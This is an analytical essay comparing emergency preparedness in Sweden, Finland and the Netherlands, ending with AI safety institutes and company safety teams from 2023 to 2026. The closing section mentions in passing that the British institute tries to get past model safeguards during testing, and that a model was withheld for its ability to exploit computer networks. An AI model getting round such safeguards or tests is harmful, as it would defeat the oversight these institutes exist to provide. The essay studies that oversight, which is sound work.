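Sweden made the first large cut before the Cold War ended. In 1987 it decided to wind up the state's industrial stocks for "peace crises", meaning trade disruptions without a war nearby, such as the oil crisis of 1973–74. Companies were to rely on their own commercial stocks instead. Gunnar Nordbeck, who led the Swedish Agency for Civil Emergency Planning (ÖCB), protested that his agency could see no change in the country's dependence on imports since 1982 that justified the extra risk. The historian Wilhelm Agrell thought the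 threat had not changed and that storage had just become too expensive.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, the Swedish government expected imports to be more secure in a crisis. It first told the Board of Agriculture to sell any food that was not essential in wartime, then decided to end food storage altogether, provided that it could buy more if needed. It expected to save SEK 200 million a year (Asplund and Furu, 2023, *Rapport om lagringsförmåga och lagringsstruktur i den svenska livsmedelskedjan*). The Board sold the last of the food in 2001, and the sales raised about SEK 1.1 billion in total. The government closed ÖCB in 2002. It also ended or renegotiated its agreements with companies whose production the country would need in a war.

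Sweden also cut its medical reserves. It burned 7.3 million protective masks and reduced its field hospitals from around fifty to two, according to *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* (Hägglund, 2020), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. In 2009 Sweden ended the monopoly of the pharmacy company that had been responsible for supplying medicines to the whole country, and nobody else took over that role.

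Oil was the exception, because Swedish law still requires importers and large fuel companies to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Hägglund and The Local list oil or fuel among the reserves that disappeared, but they probably mean state-owned stocks, since SOU, like Ingemarsdotter and Eriksson, describes the companies' duty as continuing.

ÖCB, the agency responsible for the reserves, did not defend them at the end. Nordbeck later said that he had doubted the value of storage since 1979, because factories and hospitals had come to depend on electronics and disposable plastic goods that stored raw materials could not replace. He had wanted to add other methods, such as Swedish substitutes for imports, without abolishing the stocks. By 1998 ÖCB was promoting research, training and analysis abroad under the slogan "brains instead of barns". In 2001 one of its younger employees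 recalled that the first thing they heard on joining was that the agency had left war behind.

### Neglect or a bet on peace

Much of this was a defensible risk. The danger of invasion had fallen, and around 2000 the government judged an armed attack unlikely within ten years, which proved correct. ÖCB also kept working on preparedness, but shifted its focus to peacetime dangers such as floods, radioactive fallout and infrastructure failures.

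Selling the food probably saved Sweden money as well. From 2002 to 2022 the country avoided about SEK 6.6 billion in running costs (21 × SEK 315 million). The government has proposed SEK 1.8 billion for new emergency food stocks in 2026–2028. That may buy a smaller reserve than the old one, but even three times that amount would be less than the savings. The comparison leaves out the harm a blockade would have done in those years, which is the risk Sweden took in return for the savings.

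The case for selling the reserves was weaker for crises other than war. Swedish planners in the 1970s had worried a great deal about peacetime trade disruptions, and the Soviet collapse did not reduce that risk. But by the late 1990s officials associated the reserves mainly with war, so the reserves seemed outdated once war did. The government relied on the European market for supplies in a crisis, although the EU had made no agreements on strategic goods. Ulf Dinkelspiel, a former minister for Europe who thought EU membership made Sweden safer, said in 1995 that the EU had nothing to offer on emergency supplies. Sweden was unprepared when France and Germany stopped exporting certain goods needed against Covid-19 in the spring of 2020.

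Selling also made sense only if Sweden could rebuild in time. The 1996 defence decision stressed the ability to expand again if the outlook worsened. But according to a study cited by SOU, a country cannot easily build a stockpile once it fears a shortage, because its purchases make the shortage worse. Sweden therefore had to act on early signs of danger. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, yet at the start of 2024 Sweden still had no emergency food stocks. Selling the stockpiles was a reasonable response to a lower risk of war, but Sweden's slow reaction when that risk rose again was closer to neglect.

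### The rebuilding since 2015

Sweden decided in 2015 to resume planning for "total defence", which combines military and civil preparations for war. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Sluggish expansion of civil defence* (2025) examined the next nine years and found that the government had not made clear what each agency should achieve or by when, and that work began far too late in several sectors. Short-term and irregular funding, which often weakens existing preparations, also hindered the rebuilding by making it hard for agencies to plan and recruit. The rebuilding gained real momentum only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

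Before the pandemic, Sweden's auditors had reported that the government was doing too little to secure food and medicine in a crisis. Försvarsutskottet, a parliamentary committee, discussed their findings in *Riksrevisionens rapport om livsmedels- och läkemedelsförsörjning*, from the 2018–19 session. During the pandemic, 21 regions were each responsible for their own medical supplies, with no central coordination.

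Money has followed since 2022. According to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025), civil defence funding will rise from about SEK 2.7 billion in 2022 to SEK 19.4 billion in 2028. Most of that increase is not the price of having sold the stockpiles, since it also covers shelters, rescue services and hospitals. The budget for 2026 proposed an extra SEK 12 billion or so over three years, of which about SEK 5.4 billion is more directly for supplies:

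| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local supplies of food, medicines and fuel | SEK 1,000 million | SEK 1,000 million | SEK 1,000 million |
| Emergency food stocks | SEK 500 million | SEK 600 million | SEK 700 million |
| Stocks of health care products | SEK 629 million | None | None |

Sweden has also been debating who should be required to store the goods. SOU's *En modell för svensk försörjningsberedskap* (2023) argued that the state must bear the main responsibility, although companies and local governments would do much of the work. An earlier medical inquiry had proposed a legal duty to store critical health care products, which MSB, the civil contingencies agency, supported in *Delbetänkandet SOU 2021:19 En stärkt försörjningsberedskap för hälso- och sjukvården*. For food, Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet, the rural affairs ministry, proposed a new stockpiling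 law in *Kompletterande promemoria till betänkandet Livsmedelsberedskap för en ny tid*, as an alternative to the one the 2024 inquiry had drafted. The new system's aim is modest, as the government expects supplies in a crisis to fall below their usual peacetime level, according to *Försörjningsberedskap* (2026), an article in a Swedish law journal.

### How Finland's system works

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency has about 100 staff and manages a fund outside the state budget. A 1992 law set out its purpose. The fund receives a small fee on energy. Before a reform in 2026, companies paid the fee alongside excise duty on electricity, coal, natural gas, petrol and fuel oil. According to the agency's *Funding and legislation*, the fee raised €42.5 million a year, or about €8 per resident.

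The levy helps protect Finland's reserves from the yearly competition for money. A Swedish finance minister who closed a food stockpile freed SEK 200 million a year for other spending and also raised cash from the sale. Finnish ministers gain much less by running down the reserves, because the levy goes to the fund and they would have to change the law to spend it elsewhere. They are therefore also less tempted to cut protection whose benefits will arrive after the next election.

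Companies hold part of the reserves. Fuel importers must keep stocks at their own expense, and the law also requires stocks of medicines. Hägglund reported in 2020 that Finland stored around 1,400 medicines, enough for three to twelve months. Other companies sign three- to ten-year contracts to hold more than their business needs, in return for loans or financial support. These contracts outlast most governments, so a new minister cannot quickly cancel them all to save money.

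The state's own reserve includes bread grain and seed. Most of it is in warehouses owned by Viljava, a state company whose 19 sites also handle grain for mills, exporters and importers. Viljava can store about 1.4 million tonnes, compared with a national harvest of about 3.5 million tonnes in 2022. Finland replaces old grain with new through ordinary trade, which avoids the expiry that ruined California's masks. The warehouses also stay in daily use and their staff stay practised, as with other warm capacity. The government requires at least six months' supply of bread grain, and in December 2022 it decided to increase the reserve, which then reached 8.5 months.

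Companies also help with the planning. The agency divides its work into sectors, such as food or energy, and each sector into "pools" in which companies, public authorities and voluntary organisations prepare together for disruptions. In 2024 the government chose Topi Manner, chief executive of the telecoms company Elisa, as chair, until the end of 2026, of the council that oversees this cooperation. The pools help preserve institutional memory because company specialists can stay in post when ministers change. The sectors also regularly assess how ready their part of the economy is, which gives officials a way to judge the danger besides the absence of a crisis.

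Finland has held national defence courses since 1961. Politicians, senior officials, executives and journalists attend by invitation and spend several weeks learning how the country would cope with a war or other emergency. Each new generation of leaders learns how the system works and meets the people who run it, so a new government is less likely to abolish something because none of its members know what it is for. However, attending a course does not commit anyone to paying for stockpiles, and Sweden's planners gave up their own system even though they knew it well.

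No part of the system deals directly with alarm fatigue, but Finland relies less on warnings because the levy keeps coming in even when no one has recently warned of a crisis.

### Defective masks and a shrinking levy

In the spring of 2020, the agency bought masks from China that proved unfit for hospital use, and its chief executive, Tomi Lounema, resigned that April. Protected funding had given the agency money to spend but could not ensure that it bought well in a rush.

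Weaknesses in management remained. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that since 2020 the chief executive had decided on nearly all of the agency's internal guidelines, and that the board had not carried out its legal duties for risk management. But the auditors credited the agency with reducing waste in its stocks and with other improvements since the pandemic.

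They were more worried about funding. After inflation, the levy's yearly income had almost halved since the early 2000s, and it no longer covered the cost of storage. One likely reason is that the fee fell mainly on fossil fuels. Most of the fund's €2.1 billion balance sheet was stockpiled goods, and only a small part was available to spend. Finland had avoided the sudden cuts that follow yearly votes, but its levy had still lost value gradually without a vote to cut it.

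Other authorities had also come to depend on the fund. When they did not budget for critical work, the agency sometimes paid for it, including salaries at the National Cyber Security Centre. The auditors questioned whether the fund should pay for the authorities' radio network without closer consideration. In the United States, Congress and the health department similarly used protected health funds to replace ordinary spending. The Finnish auditors also complained that the state budget did not show which spending served emergency supply, so parliament could not easily see the total cost. The government's 2024 decision on its goals for emergency supply had not mentioned cost.

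The National Emergency Supply Agency asked for a reform of the levy in 2023, in its *NESA goals for the 2023 Government Programme*. A new law that took effect on 1 April 2026 raised the fee and moved it mainly to electricity, according to the agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The agency expects the levy to raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than twice the old income and would bring the levy back to roughly its real value in the early 2000s. The fund can also borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission.

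The same law moved the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, into the state budget. This leaves more of the levy for stockpiles and gives parliament more control, but it makes funding for the agency's staff depend on yearly budget decisions, as it does for the federal staff who approve BRIC grants in the United States.

### Did the Russian border do the work?

The obvious explanation for the difference is that Finland has a long border with Russia and fought three wars during the Second World War, while Sweden has not fought a war since the early nineteenth century. In *Finland is ready for the next crisis*, Ilomäki (2025), the supply agency's chief preparedness specialist, credits Finland's preparedness to geography and history as well as policy. Stenquist concluded in a bachelor's thesis on the two countries that a history of war probably leads to better preparation in peacetime.

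Good evidence supports this view. Hägglund shows that Swedish preparations rose and fell with official judgements of the threat. Sweden resumed planning after Russia annexed Crimea and sped it up after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Finland also increased its grain reserve, and later its levy, after that invasion. Sweden's stated reasons for selling applied to Finland as well, which joined the EU on the same day and saw the same Soviet collapse. But Finnish leaders had more cause to doubt that the danger had gone for good.

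But Sweden's oil reserves survived, even though the country's geography and the official view of the threat were the same for oil as for food. The two reserves differed in who paid for them and who set the amount.

| | Swedish food | Swedish oil | Finnish grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state budget | Fuel companies, and in the end their customers | Mainly the fund that receives the energy levy |
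| Who sets the amount | The Swedish government and parliament | International and EU rules, applied through Swedish law | The Finnish government |
| What happened after 1990 | Sold by 2001 | Kept at 90 days or more | Kept, and increased after 2022 |

Abolishing the oil reserves would have saved the Swedish treasury little and broken an international agreement that dates from 1974. Their survival is the best evidence in the comparison that a reserve's design affects whether it is kept when no threat is in view. The evidence is not conclusive, because oil had caused a crisis within living memory and the rules came from outside the country. The comparison also cannot show whether the funding or the treaty did more to protect the oil.

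Sweden also rotated its food reserves through normal trade and had agreements with companies, but neither practice saved the stocks, so these parts of the Finnish design look less decisive. Finland's fund and levy are better candidates for what kept its reserves going, because they were the clearest differences in design between the two countries' food reserves.

Switzerland has no border with Russia and stayed out of both world wars, but SOU describes its food reserves as extensive. A country can therefore keep a stockpile without having a hostile neighbour. However, Switzerland is outside the EU, so it had less reason than Sweden to rely on the European market.

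Comparing only Finland and Sweden cannot show whether geography or funding design explains why Finland kept its reserves. Finland had both a threatening neighbour and protected funding for its grain, while Sweden had no such neighbour and no such funding for its food reserves. The threat may also have led to the funding design, since a country that fears invasion has more reason to create a permanent levy. Most plausibly, Finland's history made its leaders want to keep the reserves, and the levy spared them from defending that choice in every budget. A decade or more of better relations with Russia would be a stronger test. Parliament could then cut the agency's staff through the yearly budget while leaving the levy in place.

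## Dutch flood defence: an institution with its own tax, fund and commissioner

A threatening neighbour reminds Finland's leaders why they keep reserves, but the Dutch have not had a great sea flood since the night of 31 January 1953, when the North Sea broke through dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. The country still spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1 per cent of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

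Geography explains part of this. Many Dutch people live below sea or river level, and parts of the country would become waterlogged without regular pumping. The pumps and their operators are therefore warm capacity, kept in regular use. The highest dikes and the storm surge barriers are closer to idle capacity, since their full strength may not be needed for centuries.

### The water boards

The oldest water boards date from the thirteenth century, when people living behind the same dike had to agree on who would maintain it. Today 21 boards look after most dikes, control water levels and treat sewage. Voters elect most members every four years, and the law reserves a few seats on each board for farmers and managers of nature reserves.

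The boards also levy their own taxes, which they can spend only on their own tasks. As with Finland's levy, cutting flood protection therefore frees no money for schools or hospitals. Dikes still compete for money with the boards' other tasks, but these are far fewer than the items in a national budget.

Hollandse Delta is one such board, serving just over a million residents south of Rotterdam. On 26 November 2026 it adopted a budget of about €310 million for 2027 and raised its taxes by an average of 10 per cent, as reported in Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026). A single tenant will pay €272, up €24 from 2026. The board prioritised safety and essential maintenance and postponed other work to limit the increase.

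The next water board elections are due in March 2027, so the members raised taxes less than four months before facing voters. American presidents gained no detectable votes from preparedness spending, but a Dutch board member has little else to campaign on, and much of the coming investment is for sewage plants. Only about half of eligible voters take part in these elections, so the members may also be relying on most people paying them little attention.

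### Why the boards failed in 1953

The water boards had elections and taxes long before 1953, but many of their dikes were still too low in that year. Johan van Veen, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, the national waterworks agency, had been warning of this since the late 1930s. War and then post-war rebuilding took money and attention away from the dikes.

The division of flood defence among some 2,500 boards made things worse. Many boards were small and poor, and each paid mainly for its own stretch of dike. A board that strengthened its dike could still be flooded through a neighbour's, and no national standard required the neighbour to strengthen its own. Residents could not easily tell whether a dike that had held for decades would survive a worse storm.

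After the flood, the government appointed a committee to decide how high the dikes should be. At Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the water had reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level. The committee decided that defences there should withstand 5 metres, a level it expected the sea to reach about once in 10,000 years. The Delta Act of 1958 authorised the Delta Works, a series of dams and barriers that took about four decades to build. Over the same decades, the water boards merged into far fewer, larger ones that could afford more specialists.

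### The commissioner and the fund

A second Delta Act, in force since 2012, added a permanent national commissioner, who proposes a programme every year for flood safety, fresh water and adapting land use. The infrastructure minister must send the programme to both houses of parliament, and the cabinet attaches a reply to the commissioner's advice, as in the 2026 edition of Deltaprogramma, the programme's annual report. Every six years the commissioner also leads a review of the whole strategy.

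The current commissioner, Co Verdaas, is the third since 2010, so the post has survived changes of holder and government, unlike the White House pandemic office. The commissioner cannot order anyone to spend money, but the minister has to publish his advice even when it is unwelcome.

The Delta Fund pays the national share of the work. Its 2026 budget included plans up to 2039, so a ten-year dike project does not have to start again with each new government. Money left over in one year stays in the fund, and overspending comes out of the next year's money.

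But the fund is less protected than Finland's. The 2008 committee that proposed it wanted to pay for it with natural gas revenue and borrowing, but most of the money comes from the infrastructure ministry's ordinary budget. Parliament also sets the fund's budget by law each year, as in Staatsblad (2026), the official gazette. This annual vote addresses some of the democratic objections to insulated funding, but it also leaves the fund open to cuts. The fund's long horizon makes cuts visible years ahead but does not prevent them.

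### From a risk of death to a dike

Since 2017 Dutch law has aimed to give everyone behind the main dikes and dunes the same basic protection by 2050. The yearly chance that a person at a given place will die in a flood must be no more than 1 in 100,000. Officials estimate it by multiplying three numbers:

yearly risk of death = chance of a flood × share of people still there × share of those people who would die

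Suppose that half the residents of a low-lying area would leave in time and that a flood would kill 2 per cent of the rest. A flood would then kill 1 per cent of all residents (0.5 × 0.02), so the chance of a flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year to keep each resident's annual risk of dying in one to 1 in 100,000. If a storm surge came too suddenly for anyone to leave, the limit would be 1 in 2,000. Engineers then work out how high, wide and watertight each stretch of dike must be to meet the limit. The law is stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

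About 1,400 kilometres of dikes need strengthening by 2050, and the national reinforcement programme is likely to cost €14 billion to €23 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*. That is €10 million to €16 million per kilometre, though some of the money goes on locks and other structures.

Suppose that 10 kilometres of dike protect 50,000 people in the area described above, and that the chance of a flood is now 1 in 200 a year. A flood would kill about 500 people. Cutting the chance to 1 in 1,000 would prevent an average of two deaths a year (500 × (0.005 − 0.001)), or 100 over fifty years. The work would cost €100 million to €164 million, or €1.0 million to €1.6 million per death prevented, without counting the property saved. This is far below the $9 million per life that US agencies used when California gave up its mobile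 hospitals.

If only 2,000 people lived there, the cost per death prevented would be 25 times as high, at €25 million to €41 million. The work would then fail most cost-benefit tests unless the dike also protected a lot of property, but the law would still require it, because every resident is entitled to a minimum level of safety however few people live there. This costs the country more, but thinly populated areas don't have to compete with Rotterdam for money.

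### What happens when a dike fails inspection

The organisation in charge of each stretch of dike, usually a water board, must assess it against its legal standard at least once every twelve years. The law also sets a stricter warning level, so that work can begin before the dike falls below the minimum. A dike can fail the assessment without having leaked or been damaged, for example because engineers have learned more about how water seeps under it.

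If a dike falls short of the standard, its water board has to bring it up to standard through the national reinforcement programme. The state pays half of the costs, the water boards together pay 40 per cent, and the board that owns the dike pays the last 10 per cent. This lets poor boards afford expensive repairs, which many could not before 1953. The 10 per cent share gives the board a modest incentive to keep costs down.

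The assessments also make neglect easier to see. In most of the cases above, an official who cut preparedness could say that nothing had gone wrong. If a Dutch official postpones work on a dike, the assessments still show that the dike falls short of the legal standard, and opponents can cite them before any flood. But the 2050 deadline is six four-year terms away, so an official can put off a project today and still claim that the country will finish on time.

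### Reform without a Dutch disaster

The second Delta Act did not follow a flood disaster in the Netherlands. In 2007 the government asked a committee under Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, how to protect the country against rising seas over the next century and beyond. The committee reported in September 2008 and proposed the act, the fund and the commissioner.

The Netherlands had near misses in the 1990s. The Meuse flooded parts of the south in 1993, and in early 1995 about 250,000 people left their homes because officials feared the river dikes would fail, but the dikes held. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans, which showed that a rich country could lose a low-lying city. Concern about climate change was also high when the government appointed the committee.

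Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires visible harm, but in the Dutch case most of the harm happened abroad or was narrowly avoided. This fits the finding of DeLeo and colleagues that accumulated experience has more effect than a single event. But near misses do not always improve preparedness. Britain had one SARS case and still forgot the lessons of its exercise.

The Netherlands had engineers and water boards whose daily work was flood defence, and they could see what Katrina meant for Dutch dikes. Many older voters remembered the 1953 flood. The committee's requests were also cheap to grant at first, since a commissioner and a fund cost little to set up and most of the spending would come later. It is hard to say which of these factors mattered most, because all three favoured the act. The act took effect during a period of budget cuts, so a healthy budget was not the reason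 for it.

### Late dikes and ageing barriers

The reinforcement programme is moving too slowly to protect everyone behind the dikes by 2050. According to the 2026 summary of Deltaprogramma, 80 per cent of them had basic protection in 2020, and 83 per cent were expected to have it in 2030. Covering the remaining 17 per cent by 2050 would require nearly three times the 2020–2030 rate. Officials start with the most dangerous stretches, which may not be those with the most residents, so the share of people protected may understate the progress in reducing risk.

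The government maintains that reinforcement overall is on schedule for 2050. But members of parliament asked in the *Lijst van vragen* (list of questions) from the standing committee on Infrastructure and Water Management whether higher costs and delays threatened that date.

Delays had become so normal that the ministry planned more projects than the fund could pay for, assuming some would run late. In 2025 fewer ran late than it had expected, and it overspent by €183.7 million. The ministry had to cover this with money meant for 2026, and then brought forward €225 million from 2027 to keep work going.

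Two of the six storm surge barriers did not meet legal requirements in 2025, an adviser at Rijkswaterstaat said in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*, and the agency rated the barriers' condition "moderate" for the first time. One cause is outdated software at the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, which closes automatically. The adviser said that the country was still safe and that staff were watching the barriers more closely.

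The safety standard for the Maeslant barrier allows no more than one failure in 100 closures. If storms require the barrier to close once every ten years, that limit allows a failed closure about once in 1,000 years. If the sea rises and the barrier has to close every year, the same limit allows one about once a century. Not every failure would cause a flood, since there are dikes behind the barrier. But a defence can become less safe even if nobody cuts its budget or neglects its upkeep, and officials can detect this by regularly testing it against a standard.

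### Pressure on the fund

According to the province of Zuid-Holland, the measures in the Delta Fund will cost about €40 billion up to 2050, and the state has made €28 billion available, leaving a shortfall of 30 per cent. The commissioner had already called the fund too small in the 2025 Delta Programme, mainly because more dikes needed upgrading than officials had thought. In its reply to the 2026 programme, the cabinet accepted that pressure on the fund would grow and promised to study long-term financing.

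On 7 September 2026 Verdaas presented the results of the second six-yearly review and said that water spending should at least double, to 2 per cent of GDP. The Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years that summer, and the government had declared a water shortage. The insurer Allianz put the economic damage from the heat and drought at €9.2 billion.

Five weeks after the review, the government cut funding for water quality and drought projects to help pay for infrastructure upkeep. On 16 October it announced an extra €18 billion for the upkeep and renewal of roads, bridges, railways and waterworks, including the pumping station at IJmuiden, which keeps 4 million people dry, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Mega investering van 18 miljard euro voor onderhoud en vernieuwing*. The government will also withdraw money from the restoration of large lakes and estuaries from 2033 and move €567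 million to concrete structures. Karremans (2026) answered a member of parliament's questions challenging this in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*.

Vincent Karremans, the infrastructure minister, said that many of the drought and water quality projects were regional ones to which the state had only contributed, according to ANP's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten*. The water boards would now be responsible for them. A separate tax protects the boards from national cuts, but it also lets a minister shift costs to them. In Finland, other authorities had similarly left the emergency supply fund to cover some of their costs.

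Flood safety fared better than fresh water in these decisions, and its standards may be one reason. A minister who delays a freshwater project breaks no rule comparable to the 1 in 100,000 limit. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015–2021 had run late. It also thought the programme's goals were not concrete or measurable enough, according to ANP's *Dijkgraven willen meer investeringen in beschikbaarheid zoetwater*.

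But the standards cannot be the whole explanation. Dike projects also run late, and European law sets binding goals for water quality and nature, but these did not protect the funding for lakes and estuaries. Ministers may fear a deadly flood more than a dry summer.

The October cut fails one test of sound reallocation because the risk of drought had not fallen. It is easier to defend as a choice within a fixed budget, because some barriers do not meet their legal standard and many people could die if those barriers fail. The heads of twelve water boards objected that postponing drought measures would only increase the bill later.

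## Government and company bodies preparing for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

There is no agreed measure of how ready a country is for advanced AI, comparable to the legal standard Dutch engineers use to test dikes. The bodies preparing for it are also new. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test new AI models in November 2023, so neither has been through a quiet period as long as those in Sweden or California. Even so, political interest in AI safety has already fallen once and recovered.

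### The British institute

The British institute began as a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Staff test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and try to get past the safeguards meant to prevent this. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

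The institute was not created by an act of Parliament, so ministers can change its name, remit or department at will, and they have changed all three. No law requires companies to let it test their models.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted him as saying that its work "won't change". But the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

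Critics thought more had changed than Kyle admitted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute was more worried about the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, because AI systems used in defence can be vulnerable to cyberattack.

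The institute's remit had become narrower, as critics said, but its main work continued. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister still warned of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The funding does not suggest a retreat either. Mint's *AI oversight* reported that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has a budget of about £66 million a year. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and, according to The Indian Express, £360 million in government backing, which probably includes earlier grants.

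The institute kept its name in July 2026 but faced a bigger disruption. On his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished its parent department, which had existed only since 2023, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. He also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but Hogarth, still its chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. His warning matches the research on institutional amnesia. Departures would be a serious loss for the institute because it recruits people who could work for AI companies instead.

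The institute most needs access to new models made by American companies, which money can't secure. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. By September no organisation outside the United States had access to a successor, Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

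### The American institute

After President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. Like its British counterpart, the institute had no statute of its own, and companies gave it their models voluntarily.

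On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CIO Dive quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre would stay within NIST and become the industry's main contact in government for testing and research (NIST, 2025).

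Observers disagreed about how much renaming the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The two accounts described different aspects of the change. Lutnick still wanted the centre to evaluate what AI systems could do and find their vulnerabilities, so the testing continued, but the centre's main intended beneficiaries changed.

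In 2026 the centre gained a role in a new system for testing models before release, which Trump had ordered on 2 June. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn, but there is no sign that its task changed.

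| Change | What was new | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 2023: taskforce becomes AI Safety Institute | Permanent status | Work on the most capable models |
| Britain, February 2025: AI Security Institute | Crime team, closer links with defence, no focus on bias | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Britain, July 2026: same name | Move to the Cabinet Office | Mission and voluntary access |
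| United States, June 2025: CAISI | Role as industry's main contact | Testing, within NIST |
| United States, autumn 2026: CAISSI | The name | Testing, on $10 million a year |

The centre's worst problems have been in its leadership and public reporting. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safe AI systems were, and in August members of Congress began asking why. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That sum is so small that, as with the White House pandemic office, saving money is unlikely to explain the neglect.

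The administration has responded by bringing the centre closer to the White House. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there because the White House had found it hard to coordinate with the Commerce Department. By November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political staff would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money. The history of the pandemic office suggests that being in the White House gives a body more influence but also makes it easier for a new president to close. It is also easier to weaken a testing centre without anyone noticing if it no longer publishes its results.

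### The companies' teams and promises

Companies also made preparations in 2023, but these didn't last as long as the government institutes. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

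OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, a co-founder who took charge of the remaining alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI's defence resembles Tim Morrison's account of the 2018 merger at the National Security Council and has the same weakness, because no senior person is left whose main job is to defend the work.

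OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended more amicably in October 2024. It had advised the company on whether OpenAI and the wider world were ready for AI that could do most human work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its other members elsewhere. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

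Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment, the most demanding in the policy, for cases in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the world could become less safe. In place of the commitment, it promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

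The argument is reasonable, but it could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because a company with a comfortable lead loses little by stopping. If Anthropic gives up the promise whenever the race is close, outsiders can't rely on it in the situation they most fear. But a company that keeps an impossible promise on paper and breaks it in a crisis misleads people about how well they are protected.

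These decisions also show that a company can drop a safeguard with the agreement of only a few people. A government that closes an institute may have to answer to a legislature, but nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on how much computing power the team received. OpenAI's staff could resign and criticise the company in public.

### How attention returned in 2026

Politicians' interest in AI safety began to recover before the year's best-known incident, the breach of Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting new models. Under the order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

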